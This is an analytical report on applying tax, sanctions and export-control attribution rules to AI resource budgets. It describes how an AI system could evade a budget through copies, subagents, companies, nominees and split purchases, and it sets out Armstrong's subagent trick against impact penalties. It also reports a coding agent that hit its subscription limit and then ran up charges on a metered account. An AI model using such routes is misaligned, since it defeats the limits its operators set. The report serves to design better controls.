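# Anti-avoidance rules in tax, corporate and financial law as models for closing loopholes in AI resource budgets

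## Resource budgets for AI systems and the ways around them

A resource budget is an upper limit on what an AI system may hold or use. The limit may be set in money, accelerator-hours (one hour's use of one of the specialised chips that run AI models), accounts, or anything else a designer can count. Taxpayers, investors and people under sanctions have long got around legal limits by putting assets in someone else's name, and legislatures and courts have responded with anti-avoidance rules. These rules count a holding against the person who actually benefits from or controls it, add together the holdings of linked parties, treat split transactions as one, and classify an arrangement by what it does rather than by what its documents call it. An AI system that can start other programs, act through companies or pay people could avoid a budget in much the same ways. Its budget therefore needs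 an attribution rule, which settles whose budget a holding counts against.

### What a budget is for

Operating systems have limited programs' resources for decades. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes how the operating system allots each running program some memory, processor time and file access, regardless of the program's purpose, and terminates it if it exceeds its allotment. This works badly for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, because how much it should spend depends on what the goal is worth. Terminating the agent at the limit also discards half-finished plans, and by then it may already have spent the money or taken an irreversible action. The alternative is a budget fitted to the goal, set in money, time, computation or even risk (the probability of an irreversible error).

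The everyday reason to set a resource budget for an AI system is to control spending. *Agent Contracts* (2026) repeats a second-hand story from late 2025 about a research system of four agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. They ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, and the team had set no budget and had no live monitoring of costs. Smaller cases are easy to find. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions a student who used up a whole course's allowance of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. The same paper notes that a crude usage limit also wastes money when the system reaches it halfway through a job.

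*BAGEN* (2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget from its external budget. The internal budget covers the tokens of the agent's own reasoning. If the agent has generated C tokens by the end of the task and the cap is B, the requirement is C ≤ B. The external budget covers the outside resources the agent commits, such as warehouse space or credit. An operator can usually meter tokens because they pass through its own equipment. External commitments are visible only where somebody records them, under whatever name that person uses, and this causes most of the problems with attribution.

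Safety is another, more contested reason for resource budgets. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent may gather them whatever its goal is. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a qualified case for it. The paper argues that even agents with scruples about their own conduct might on balance favour options that leave them more powerful, and that when agents want different things, one agent's power comes partly at another's expense. It expressly does not claim that advanced AI is therefore a catastrophic threat.

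Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claims that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the leading arguments do not establish the last claim. Money would help with many of his own goals, he notes, but he would not rob a bank. Part of his evidence is weak. He asked a language model whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined, which shows what the model can say about ethics but little about what an agent would do with access to money. His distinction still holds, though, and it helps show that a designer who sets a budget need only assume that a system might sometimes acquire more than its operator intended.

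### A budget as something to prove

The most exacting proposal for enforcing limits on AI systems is guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put forward as an alternative to relying on tests. Testers can search for months and miss a failure that users find within a day. The authors want a quantitative guarantee instead, such as a formal proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and they would build it from three parts:

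- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

A cap on accelerator-hours looks like an ideal specification. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications from Level 0 (none) to Level 7 (everything humans might want, in every context), and puts hand-written specifications for limited, tractable properties at Level 3. "No more than 1,000 hours" belongs at that level and doesn't require a definition of "harm". In a similar example from the paper, an AI model allocates capacity in a compute centre. The specification includes compliance with legal caps on compute, and the world model covers the centre's tenants,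 resource allocation and secured hardware.

A proof built on that model would cover the hours used inside that centre, but not hours that a helpful contractor rents in a different one, because the model doesn't include the contractor. Dalrymple and colleagues define the world model more broadly, to include every potential effect that bears on the specification, which for a budget means companies, contracts and people. But they concede that nobody can model social phenomena as rigorously as sensors. They also give a simple way to estimate how much errors in the model weaken a proof. If the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that the system complies for n steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it will comply in reality. Suppose a verifier checks a budget every hour for thirty days, so that n = 720, and the model of who holds what has a one-in-a-thousand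 chance of error each hour. Even a flawless proof would then guarantee only that the chance of compliance is at least 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 49%.

Like the model, the specification can fail. Designers usually replace a hard concept with a proxy they can measure, and the authors warn of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once somebody optimises against it. For example, "hours registered to the system's account" is a proxy for "hours the system can use", and the two match well enough until the cap begins to limit the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts imperfect specification as a problem for the whole programme of formal certification, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. The proposed alternative is a guardrail that blocks an action if any plausible interpretation of the specification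 gives too high a probability of a violation. This would be safe for budgets but might be unusable, because "holds" has so many plausible readings that a busy system might never be able to make a purchase. Somebody would also still have to decide which readings count as plausible.

### Where the system ends

The word "system" needs as much care as "holds". In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that is told to speed up the internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents to probe the router. Are the original and its copies one agent or eighteen? The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agents as lasting units with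 coherent goals.

A resource budget has to attach to at least one entity, such as the human principal or each running instance. If it attaches to the principal, all the copies share one allowance. If it attaches to each instance, the total allowance grows with every copy. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a commercial model whose maker advertises swarms of up to 100 subagents. A limit of 1,000 hours per instance would let one parent and its 100 subagents use 101,000 hours.

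Copies are one way round a narrowly drawn budget. The others are subagents, companies, hired people, borrowed accounts and split purchases.

A subagent is an AI process that another AI system, its parent, starts or instructs to do part of the parent's work. The two need not be similar. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes agents that use programmable cryptocurrency wallets to rent computing time and hire specialised agents. A wallet's owner can program it to impose daily limits and require approvals. Those restrictions apply only to that wallet, so money paid to a hired agent is subject only to the restrictions on the hired agent's wallet, if there are any. A designer can narrow this loophole by making every subagent, including subagents of subagents, draw on its parent's budget.

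Companies work in a similar way, except that the law encourages people to treat them as separate holders. Arbel and colleagues would go further and create the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, and which holds money and computing power in its own name. They intend it to prevent anonymity by making every act of an A-corp traceable to an identifiable owner. But if a budget counts only the resources held in the AI system's own name, each new company gives the system a fresh allowance.

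A hired person can act as a nominee, someone who holds an asset in his own name for someone else. If a contractor rents a server and lets the AI system use it, the rental is recorded in the contractor's name. A system can achieve the same without a person's cooperation by using that person's account. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports that a coding agent reached his subscription limit and then wrote a program to continue through a metered account, which cost $453 in a day. The folder in which he ran the agent contained a file with the access key for a paid account. The subscription limit held, but it did not cover usage on the metered account. This is a single unverified report, and the user accepts part of the blame.

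Control over an agent's accounts may limit it more than control over its money. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent can fund itself only if its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs, E[R] ≥ C, where C includes inference, tools, cloud rental, transaction fees and failed attempts. Once an agent meets this condition, an allowance from its operator no longer limits its spending. But it still runs on a particular host, or through an account that someone opened by proving an identity, and shutting down that host or account stops the agent however much money it has. An agent with access to several people's accounts has several such hosts, so shutting down one may not stop it.

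In a split purchase, the same holder divides one transaction into several smaller ones. If any purchase above 100 hours needs approval, the holder can obtain 300 hours without it by making five purchases of 60 hours each.

An agent can defeat a limit in these ways without intending to. It may hand work to subagents because that is faster, or buy in small lots because the supplier sells that way.

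### Armstrong's subagents

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, studied a purer version of the problem in 2020. His target was the impact penalty, a term that designers subtract from an agent's reward to keep it from changing the world too much or becoming too powerful. It amounts to a budget on power. The version that he examined most closely is attainable utility preservation, which Alex Turner and colleagues developed. For an agent in state s considering action a, the penalty is

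Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect on some auxiliary goal i if it took the action in question and from then on pursued i as well as it could. An agent that can suddenly achieve many more goals than before has probably gained power, and pays for it.

Armstrong's simplest example is in *Appendix*, the first post of a series. A robot must reach a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, which stand for great power. The auxiliary goal is to press a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, so each step toward or away from a teleporter changes what the robot could achieve and incurs a penalty. A heavy enough penalty works in this simple case, making the robot zigzag down the corridor so that it is always two moves from the nearest alcove.

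If the parts for another robot are within reach, the first robot can assemble it without changing its own distance from a teleporter, so the assembly incurs no penalty. The first robot then stands still, which also incurs no penalty. The new robot walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and collects the reward, while the penalty measures only the first robot's abilities.

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, shows how to program a powerful helper so that its existence does not raise the agent's abilities as the penalty measures them. The penalty depends on how well the agent would do if it pursued the auxiliary goal. The helper is programmed to do nothing until it sees that the agent is not pursuing that goal, and after that to do as it likes. The agent never actually pursues the goal, so the helper is free almost at once, even though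 it would do nothing in the hypothetical case that determines the penalty.

An agent that uses a subagent to escape the penalty has to give up some of its control. In another of Armstrong's layouts, the agent starts eight moves from the red button, and the penalty on approaching to distance d is max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸), where the discount factor γ makes later rewards worth less. With γ at 0.9, an agent one step from the button incurs a penalty of 0.90 − 0.43 = 0.47. A subagent on the same square adds nothing to the penalty, because its maker is still eight moves away. But if the maker could shout "go south!" and the subagent would obey, the maker could have the button pressed within a turn, and the penalty would return. A person who uses a nominee normally keeps control of him by contract or by threat, but Armstrong's agent doesn't need to, because it has built a helper with the same goal. An attribution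 rule that counted only what a system controls would miss that helper.

Whether the trick succeeds depends on what the penalty measures and on its baseline, the imaginary state of affairs with which it compares the real one. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had merely skipped its latest action, and under it an agent that has finished building can bring every later penalty to zero by doing nothing. Armstrong compared three measures:

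| Impact measure | What it penalises | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in a long list of facts about the world | Subagent defeats it | It holds |
| Relative reachability | Loss of the ability to reach other states of the world | Subagent defeats it | It holds |
| Attainable utility preservation | Changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals | Subagent defeats it | Subagent mostly defeats it |

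He considered it certain that an agent could build a suitable subagent under the first two measures and probable under the third. The pattern in the last column makes sense given what each measure tracks. A measure based on a list of facts about the world registers a change no matter who causes it. Relative reachability does refer to the agent, but it penalises the agent for becoming weaker, and a subagent does not help the agent avoid that penalty. Attainable utility preservation is meant to limit the strength of one particular agent, so a subagent can hold the strength instead. A cap on the hours available to one system likewise limits only that system.

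In a reply under *Appendix*, Turner called the objection the main open challenge left in impact measurement. He proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and instead penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. He reasoned that an agent gathers power to serve that goal, so penalising this ability directly leaves no gap to exploit and no reason to build the subagent. Armstrong answered that the new penalty still vanishes whenever the agent does nothing. He also described how an agent could build the subagent without being penalised. The agent programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if construction finishes on time, and to start work immediately if construction finishes a turn late. Building and pausing then have the same expected value at every step, so the agent incurs no penalty. In his view, the underlying fault is that an agent can change what the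 penalty measures by adding restrictions to its own future actions.

Turner basically agreed and left the problem open. He did not think it doomed the approach, because earlier objections had turned out to concern design choices that could be fixed, but he granted that this problem remained after all his other improvements. The whole exchange assumes that reward specifies an agent's goal, which Turner has since come to regard as a misconception about how trained systems work. The argument shows that the gap is there for a system that would exploit it, but it concerns only ideal maximisers in toy worlds, so it does not indicate how often a real system would do so.

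The obvious fix is to extend the rule to the system's subagents, which requires a way to identify them. Armstrong, in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, called identifying subagents in general an unsolved problem and said he suspected it was unsolvable. Elsewhere he gives the example of a boulder that the agent sets rolling towards the button. The boulder achieves the agent's aim, but it makes no sense to ask what it might have decided instead. A reply in the same thread argued that no definition is needed, because it is enough to recognise the state of affairs before the subagent existed and penalise departures from it. That is easy in a grid with a known starting position. An operator who logs everything that a system starts, pays and signs from its first day has a rough equivalent of that starting position, as long as the log is complete.

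### Avoidance and evasion, bright lines and standards

Lawyers would sort these manoeuvres by whether they break the rule. Avoidance complies with the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, while evasion breaks the law, usually with some concealment. If a budget doesn't mention split purchases, an agent that buys 300 hours in five lots avoids the approval requirement, while one that forges the approval evades it. Detection and enforcement are the remedy for evasion, but they don't help against avoidance, where every record may be accurate and the rule itself needs changing. Researchers have drawn up a taxonomy of ways around the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

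Bengio and colleagues explicitly make the comparison with tax, suggesting that a corporation employing a large team of lawyers to find loopholes is doing what AI researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking, which means scoring well on an objective as written rather than as intended. The comparison holds for the outcome but is weaker for the state of mind, because the lawyers know what the legislature wanted, while a trained system may have nothing that corresponds to that knowledge.

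The rule can be a bright line or a standard. A bright-line rule depends on facts that anyone can check without judgement, such as a percentage or a number of hours. A standard requires judgement, for example about whether an arrangement is reasonable or whether its main purpose was to get round the cap. The AI developer Anthropic weighed the same choice when it published a new constitution for its Claude models. It wrote that specific rules make a model's conduct more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations that nobody foresaw. Bright lines have a further drawback for budgets, because anyone who wants to avoid one knows exactly where to stop. A standard can catch arrangements that the drafters never imagined, but a person or program has to make a judgement each time it is applied.

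### The running example

This report tests each legal rule on one invented example, with the same figures throughout. The example assumes that an AI system can own shares and make contracts as a person can.

System R may command 1,000 accelerator-hours a month, and any single purchase above 100 hours needs human approval. Both numbers are bright lines. "Command" is not, and the budget does not define it. The holdings for the month are these:

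| Holder | Accelerator-hours | Connection with R |
|---|---|---|
| R | 600 | The system itself |
| Company A | 200 | R owns 50% of A |
| Company B | 400 | A owns 50% of B |
| Company D | 300 | R owns 40% of D and by contract decides how D uses its hours |
| Contractor H | 150 | H rents the hours in his own name on R's instructions |
| R2 | 500 | R2 is a copy of R and has the same operator |

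## Tracing what is owned through chains of companies

System R's own account shows 600 accelerator-hours, well below its cap, but Companies A and B hold another 600 between them. How many of those count as R's depends on how the attribution rule treats a chain of ownership. Tax and sanctions lawyers have dealt with the same question for decades, mostly by either multiplying the ownership shares along the chain or checking whether each share reaches a set percentage.

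### Two ways to count

Proportional attribution counts a share of a company's holdings equal to the share of the company that somebody owns. Along a chain the shares multiply, so R's half of A and A's half of B give R a quarter of B. Where several chains lead to the same company, their shares add up. An AI system with h₀ hours in its own name therefore has a total of

h₀ + Σⱼ pⱼhⱼ

where hⱼ is the number of hours that company j holds and pⱼ is the system's share of that company, multiplied along each chain and added across chains. With 40% of Company D's 300 hours added, R's total is 600 + 100 + 100 + 120 = 920, which is under the cap.

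Section 544 of the US tax code, as reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 544 Rules for determining stock ownership*, treats shares that a company owns as belonging proportionately to its shareholders, however small their stakes. This helps determine whether a company is a personal holding company, a type that Congress taxes specially because shareholders can use it to avoid income tax.

Threshold attribution counts all of a company's holdings once ownership reaches a set percentage, and none below it. With the threshold at 50%, all of A's 200 hours count toward R's total because R owns half of A, and all of B's 400 count because A owns half of B. None of D's hours count because R owns only 40% of D. The total is 600 + 200 + 400 = 1,200, which is over the cap.

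The counts differ because proportional attribution measures value, roughly what R would receive if every company distributed its assets to its shareholders. Threshold attribution instead treats a large stake as a sign that the owner can use all of the company's assets. Even a 50% stake is an unreliable sign of this, because its owner cannot outvote whoever owns the other half.

The choice also matters when several AI systems each have a budget. Suppose a second, unrelated system owns the other half of A. Proportional attribution splits A's 200 hours between the two budgets, 100 each. Threshold attribution charges all 200 to both. This works if the aim is to limit what each system can access, but an operator who added up the charges to find its systems' total computing would count A's hours twice.

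### The sanctions office's 50 Percent Rule

The best-known threshold rule is the 50 Percent Rule of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions. When OFAC "blocks" a person, Americans must freeze any of that person's property they hold and stop dealing with him. OFAC publishes the names of blocked persons, but a blocked person could still do business through a company that is not on the list. The rule therefore automatically blocks any company in which blocked persons own 50% or more, directly or indirectly.

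OFAC treats blocked persons as "indirectly" owning a company's stake in another company only if they own at least 50% of the company that holds the stake. If they do, the whole stake counts as theirs, without being multiplied by their ownership percentage. The same test applies at each link in the chain.

OFAC's guidance contains five examples. In the table, X is the blocked person, and P, Q and T are companies. The last column, which is not part of OFAC's test, gives the share that proportional attribution would produce.

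| Example | Who owns what | X's stake as OFAC counts it | Result | X's stake if shares multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X has 50% of P; P has 50% of Q | 50% of Q | Q is blocked | 25% |
| 2 | X has 50% of P and 50% of Q; P and Q each have 25% of T | 50% of T | T is blocked | 25% |
| 3 | X has 50% of P and 10% of Q; P has 40% of Q | 50% of Q | Q is blocked | 30% |
| 4 | X has 50% of P and 25% of Q; P and Q each have 25% of T | 25% of T | T is not blocked | 18.75% |
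| 5 | X has 25% of P and 25% of Q; P and Q each have 50% of T | 0% of T | T is not blocked | 25% |

The first example has the same structure as R, A and B. X owns half of P, which makes P a blocked person. P owns half of Q, so Q is blocked too. In the second example, X has two indirect stakes in T of 25% each, and OFAC adds them. In the third, OFAC adds a direct stake of 10% to an indirect one of 40%.

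In the fourth example, the route through P still gives X 25% of T. Q's 25% of T does not count, because X owns only 25% of Q. X's total stake is therefore 25%, and T is not blocked. In the fifth example, X owns 25% of each of the two companies that together own all of T, so OFAC counts his stake in T as zero.

Measured by value, X owns the same share of T in the fifth example as he does of the blocked companies in the first two. T escapes blocking because of where the small stakes sit in the chain. X could own much more of T without it being blocked. Suppose he owns 49% of T directly and 49% of P, P owns the other 51% of T, and an outsider owns the remaining 51% of P. None of X's direct stakes reaches 50%, so T is not blocked, yet X's share by value is 49% + (0.49 × 51%), or about 74%. Adding another such company between the outsider and P would raise it to about 87%. The outsider has the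 majority at every level and could in principle shut X out, so the arrangement suits X only if the outsider is friendly or works for him.

The rule was once easier to avoid. OFAC's guidance dates from 2008, and its answers to questions about the Russia and Ukraine sanctions originally said that the stakes of different blocked persons should not be added together. Two blocked persons could therefore own most of a company without it being blocked, as long as each held less than half. *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* (2014), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that OFAC reversed this position on 13 August 2014. A company is now blocked if two blocked persons each own 25% of it, even if they don't know each other and were blocked under different sanctions programmes. OFAC gave companies no transition period.

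According to the same note, a company stops being blocked if blocked persons reduce their combined stake below 50% in a sale wholly outside US jurisdiction. Any of its property that had already come into the United States, or into an American's possession, stays frozen. OFAC separately addressed sales that change little beyond the paperwork in its 2026 guidance on sham transactions.

The 50 Percent Rule covers ownership but not control. A blocked person who owns 30% of a company's shares does not cause the company to be blocked, even by appointing its whole board, although OFAC urges caution in dealing with such companies and can still add them to its list by name. Similarly, R controls D's 300 hours by contract but owns only 40% of D's shares, so OFAC's method would count none of those hours.

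### The Affiliates Rule

Until 2025, the US restricted exports to certain foreign organisations without tracing what those organisations owned. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and anyone who wants to send them controlled American goods generally needs a licence. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) describes the bureau's earlier "legally distinct" standard. The restrictions on a listed company also applied to its branches, even those trading under another name, because a branch is legally part of the company. They did not apply to a subsidiary with its own legal personality unless the bureau listed it separately.

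Listed companies could therefore set up a new foreign company and order through it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security found that company and published a rule adding its name, the owner could set up another. The bureau cited this risk of evasion, and the effort of keeping up with it, as its reasons for abandoning the standard. An operator who named R's companies one by one in the budget would face the same problem, probably in a worse form, since software can complete the forms for a new company faster than a committee can meet to add its name.

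The bureau published the replacement, the Affiliates Rule, on 30 September 2025, with effect from the day before. It copies OFAC's test, so a foreign company is subject to the restrictions if listed parties own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. In the bureau's example, one listed company owns 35% of an unlisted company and another owns 15%. The unlisted company comes under the restrictions, and so does any foreign company in which it holds a 50% stake. If the listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, regardless of which owner has the larger stake.

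The bureau asked the public whether a 50% threshold was too high. It argued for keeping 50% mostly on practical grounds, since exporters already checked for that figure under OFAC's rule. It also kept a more flexible standard for companies below the threshold. Officials can still list such a company if they have specific facts suggesting a risk, and a significant minority stake or shared directors is a "red flag" that obliges the exporter to look further. Exporters are strictly liable, so an honest mistake about who owns a customer is no defence, and the bureau added a duty to resolve the question when an exporter cannot establish ownership.

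This moves much of the work from the regulator to the exporter. Exporters used to compare a customer's name with a published list, but under the new rule that list is no longer complete, and they have to find out who owns the customer. The number of extra licence applications looked small by comparison. The bureau estimated, when it later suspended the rule, that exporters would submit 245 fewer over the year.

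The rule was in force for six weeks. On 30 October 2025 the United States announced that it would pause the rule as part of a trade deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from 10 November for listed companies everywhere, not just Chinese ones, and provided for the whole text to return automatically a year later. Shortly before the rule was due to return, the two governments extended their truce, and the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027.

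*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the bureau gave no substantive reason for the extra two months. The bureau has also yet to respond to public comments on the original rule. In late November 2026 the National Law Review still gave 10 January as the date the rule would return, but warned that Washington might extend the suspension again or end it abruptly. Nothing in this history suggests that the ownership test failed. It also provides very little evidence that the test works, because a temporary licence exempted many dealings in allied countries and with joint ventures during those six weeks. While the rule is suspended, the "legally distinct" approach, which the bureau had called inadequate, applies again.

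A newer rule from the same bureau is closer to a budget for computing power. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers companies that use advanced chips remotely, through data centres abroad, if they or their ultimate parents have headquarters in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives such a company more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of computing capacity. Access through an intermediary counts, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau totals the capacity of linked data centres. The threshold applies to the amount of computing a company can use, whoever owns the machines. Ownership matters only when the exporter identifies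 the company's ultimate parent, which doesn't involve multiplying shareholdings along the chain.

### The mixed form in tax law

Section 318 of the US Internal Revenue Code, *Constructive ownership of stock*, also combines a threshold with a proportional share. It applies only where another provision calls for it, such as the one on companies that buy back their own shares. The tax on a seller in a buyback can depend on how far his stake in the company has really fallen, and it has hardly fallen if his wife or another company of his holds the rest of the shares. Section 318 therefore treats him as the owner of certain shares that belong to others, which tax lawyers call constructive ownership.

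Under the section, a shareholder with less than 50% of a company counts as owning none of the shares that the company holds. A shareholder with 50% or more counts as owning a proportional share of them, so someone with 60% of a company that holds 100 shares in another counts as owning 60 of those. The threshold is 50% of the company's value, so if the company has issued several classes of shares, somebody has to value them, which makes the threshold less clear-cut than it looks.

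Partnerships have no minimum stake for attribution, so a partner with 10% counts as owning 10% of whatever shares the partnership holds. A trust's beneficiary also counts as owning a proportional share, based on an actuarial estimate of what his interest is worth. In the other direction, from owner to company, the section uses pure threshold attribution. If someone owns 50% or more of a company, the company counts as owning all of that person's shares.

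An option to buy shares counts as owning them, and so does an option to acquire such an option. The regulations that contain the Internal Revenue Service's *Constructive ownership as actual ownership; exceptions* (2010) give an example with two people who each own 50 of a company's 100 shares. One has an option on 25 of the other's shares and an option to acquire a further option on the remaining 25, so that person counts as owning all 100. This rule stops people from avoiding an ownership test by giving up shares while keeping the right to take them back.

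Section 318 also limits how far attribution can go. Constructive ownership generally counts as actual ownership at the next step, so the section can follow a chain. Attribution between family members is an exception and applies only once. If a father and his two sons each own a third of a company, each son counts as owning his father's third as well as his own, but not his brother's, because that would require two family steps, from brother to father and from father to son.

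Congress added another limit in 1964, when it abolished what the Internal Revenue Code calls sidewise attribution. Shares attributed to a company or trust from one of its owners or beneficiaries can no longer be attributed from there to another owner or beneficiary. Two unrelated beneficiaries of the same trust, for example, do not count as owning each other's shares. Shares can still be attributed up from a company to its owner and then down to another company, so if one person owns all of two companies, shares that the first company holds also count as the second's.

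R's case shows why this limit is needed. Suppose the other half of A belongs to a large business with 10,000 accelerator-hours of its own, and section 318 applied to hours instead of shares, without the limit. Because the business owns 50% of A, all of its hours would pass down to A, and half of them would then pass up to R. R would be counted as having 5,000 hours, five times its cap, even though they belong to an unrelated business and R has no way of using them.

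The limit has an exception for options. If a trust has an option to buy one beneficiary's shares, the trust counts as owning them because of the option, so they can pass through it to the other beneficiary. The same happens in families, because the section applies the option rule to shares that a person could be treated as owning through both a relative and an option.

On R's actual holdings, section 318 would give 800 hours. R passes the gate at A, so half of A's 200 hours count. The calculation for B's 400 hours starts at the bottom of the chain. A owns half of B, so it counts as owning 200 of those hours, and half of those 200 then pass to R. D is below the gate at 40% and adds nothing. The order of the steps matters, because a programmer who started at the top would find that R has 25% of B, conclude that R fails the gate there, and arrive at 700. The companies' legal form also matters,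 because if D were a partnership, 120 of its hours would count and the total would be 920.

### What each choice costs

If R then sells one percentage point of A, its stake falls to 49%. Under threshold attribution, A no longer counts toward R's total, and neither does B, which R held only through A, so the total falls from 1,200 hours to 600. Under proportional attribution, it falls from 920 to 916. The sale barely changes what R owns and may not change what R can use.

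| Rule | R owns 50% of A | R owns 49% of A |
|---|---|---|
| R's own account only | 600 | 600 |
| Proportional attribution | 920 | 916 |
| Threshold attribution at 50% | 1,200 | 600 |
| Section 318, applied to hours | 800 | 600 |
| Full count from 50%, proportional share below | 1,320 | 1,014 |

Any threshold creates a sudden drop like the one at 50%, and lowering the threshold only moves the drop. At 40% the rule would also count D and bring the total to 1,500, but R could then sell one percentage point of D and just over ten of A to bring the total back to 600. If an AI system looked for the cheapest plan that satisfied its budget, selling a single point of A would probably be one of the first options it found.

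Two of the legal devices make it harder for R to avoid the threshold by selling a percentage point. If R sold the point but kept an option to buy it back, section 318 would still treat R as the owner of 50%. R could also sell on the last day of the month, when the operator checks, and buy the point back the next day. OFAC's treatment of sales suggests that the operator should count a company's hours for the whole month if R's stake reached the threshold on any day in it.

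Proportional attribution has no threshold at which the counted amount suddenly jumps, but it undercounts holdings that a system can use in full. R decides what D does with all 300 of its hours, yet only 120 count toward R's total. If R could in practice also use everything that A and B hold, it would control 1,500 hours, but its calculated total would be 920.

Longer chains make this worse. Suppose an AI system has 600 hours, which leaves 400 under the cap, and owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second company that owns 51% of a third. The system has a majority at every link, so it can normally decide what the last company does. But its share by value is only 0.51³, or about 13%, so the last company could hold 3,000 hours and add only 398 to the system's count. With ten links, the last company could hold more than 330,000 hours before the system reached the cap. Setting up companies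 costs money and takes time, which limits this somewhat in practice, but much less than the cap is supposed to.

Threshold attribution would catch that chain because every link is above 50%. It would miss the arrangement in which X holds 74% of a company by value through stakes of 49%, which proportional attribution would catch. Section 318 combines the two methods in a way that suits a tax authority but not a budget, because it ignores stakes below the threshold and counts what is held through larger stakes only in proportion. For R, it gives a lower figure than either method alone.

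The opposite combination is stricter. If R owns 50% or more of a company, everything that the company and its own subsidiaries hold would count towards R's total. Below 50%, only a proportional share would count. R starts at 600 + 600 + 120 = 1,320 hours. Its total still drops abruptly when its stake in A falls below 50%, but selling one point is no longer enough to bring R under the cap. After that sale, the 600 hours that A and B hold count at 49%, and R's total is 1,014. R would have to cut its stake in A to 46% to comply.

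This version also has a drawback, because it counts all of B's 400 hours against R's budget although R's share of B by value is only a quarter and R may have no say in how B uses them. An operator may accept that if its main worry is a system gathering more computing power than anyone intended, but may not if it wants R to be able to invest in ordinary companies, since a modest stake in a cloud provider would use up the whole budget. The strict version still counts only 120 of D's 300 hours, because it is also based only on shares.

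A program can apply any of these rules in a fraction of a second if it has a table of who owns what percentage of which company. The arithmetic requires no judgement once the drafters have fixed the threshold, the order of the steps and the measurement date. The program needs a special method for companies that own parts of each other, because the chain of ownership never ends. It also depends on ownership records, which may be missing or false.

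## Adding together holders who act as one

R2 holds 500 accelerator-hours and has the same operator as System R, but R owns no part of it, so a program could follow every chain of ownership from R through its companies without reaching R2. Tax, commodities and securities law can each add holders together even when none of them owns another. Tax law does this when the holders have the same owners, securities law when there is an agreement between them, and commodities law when either is true or when one person makes their decisions.

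### Companies with the same owners

If every company may claim a tax benefit once, an owner has a reason to split one business into several companies. One such benefit in the United States was the surtax exemption, which exempted a company's profit up to a set amount from part of the corporate tax. Section 1561 of the tax code allowed a "controlled group of corporations" only one exemption in total, according to a 1982 Supreme Court opinion reproduced on FindLaw.

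The definition of such a group is in section 1563, the U.S. Code's *Definitions and special rules*. A parent company forms a group with any subsidiary of which it owns at least 80%, and with companies that those subsidiaries own to the same extent. Companies without a common parent form a "brother-sister" group if five or fewer people own more than half of each company, by votes or by value. Each person's stake counts only as far as it is identical in every company, so in practice it is that person's smallest stake that counts. If sᵢⱼ is person i's share of company j, the companies form a group when

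Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ > 50%

Suppose X and Y own 70% and 30% of one company, and 40% and 60% of another:

| Owner | First company | Second company | Identical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Y | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The identical part is 70%, so the two companies are a group. X and Y could avoid this by rearranging their shares, while still owning all of both companies between them. If X held 75% of the first company and 25% of the second, and Y held the rest, their identical part would be 25% + 25% = 50%, and the test requires more than 50%. Adding owners also works. If ten people each own a tenth of each company, they have exactly the same stakes in both, but no five of them own more than half.

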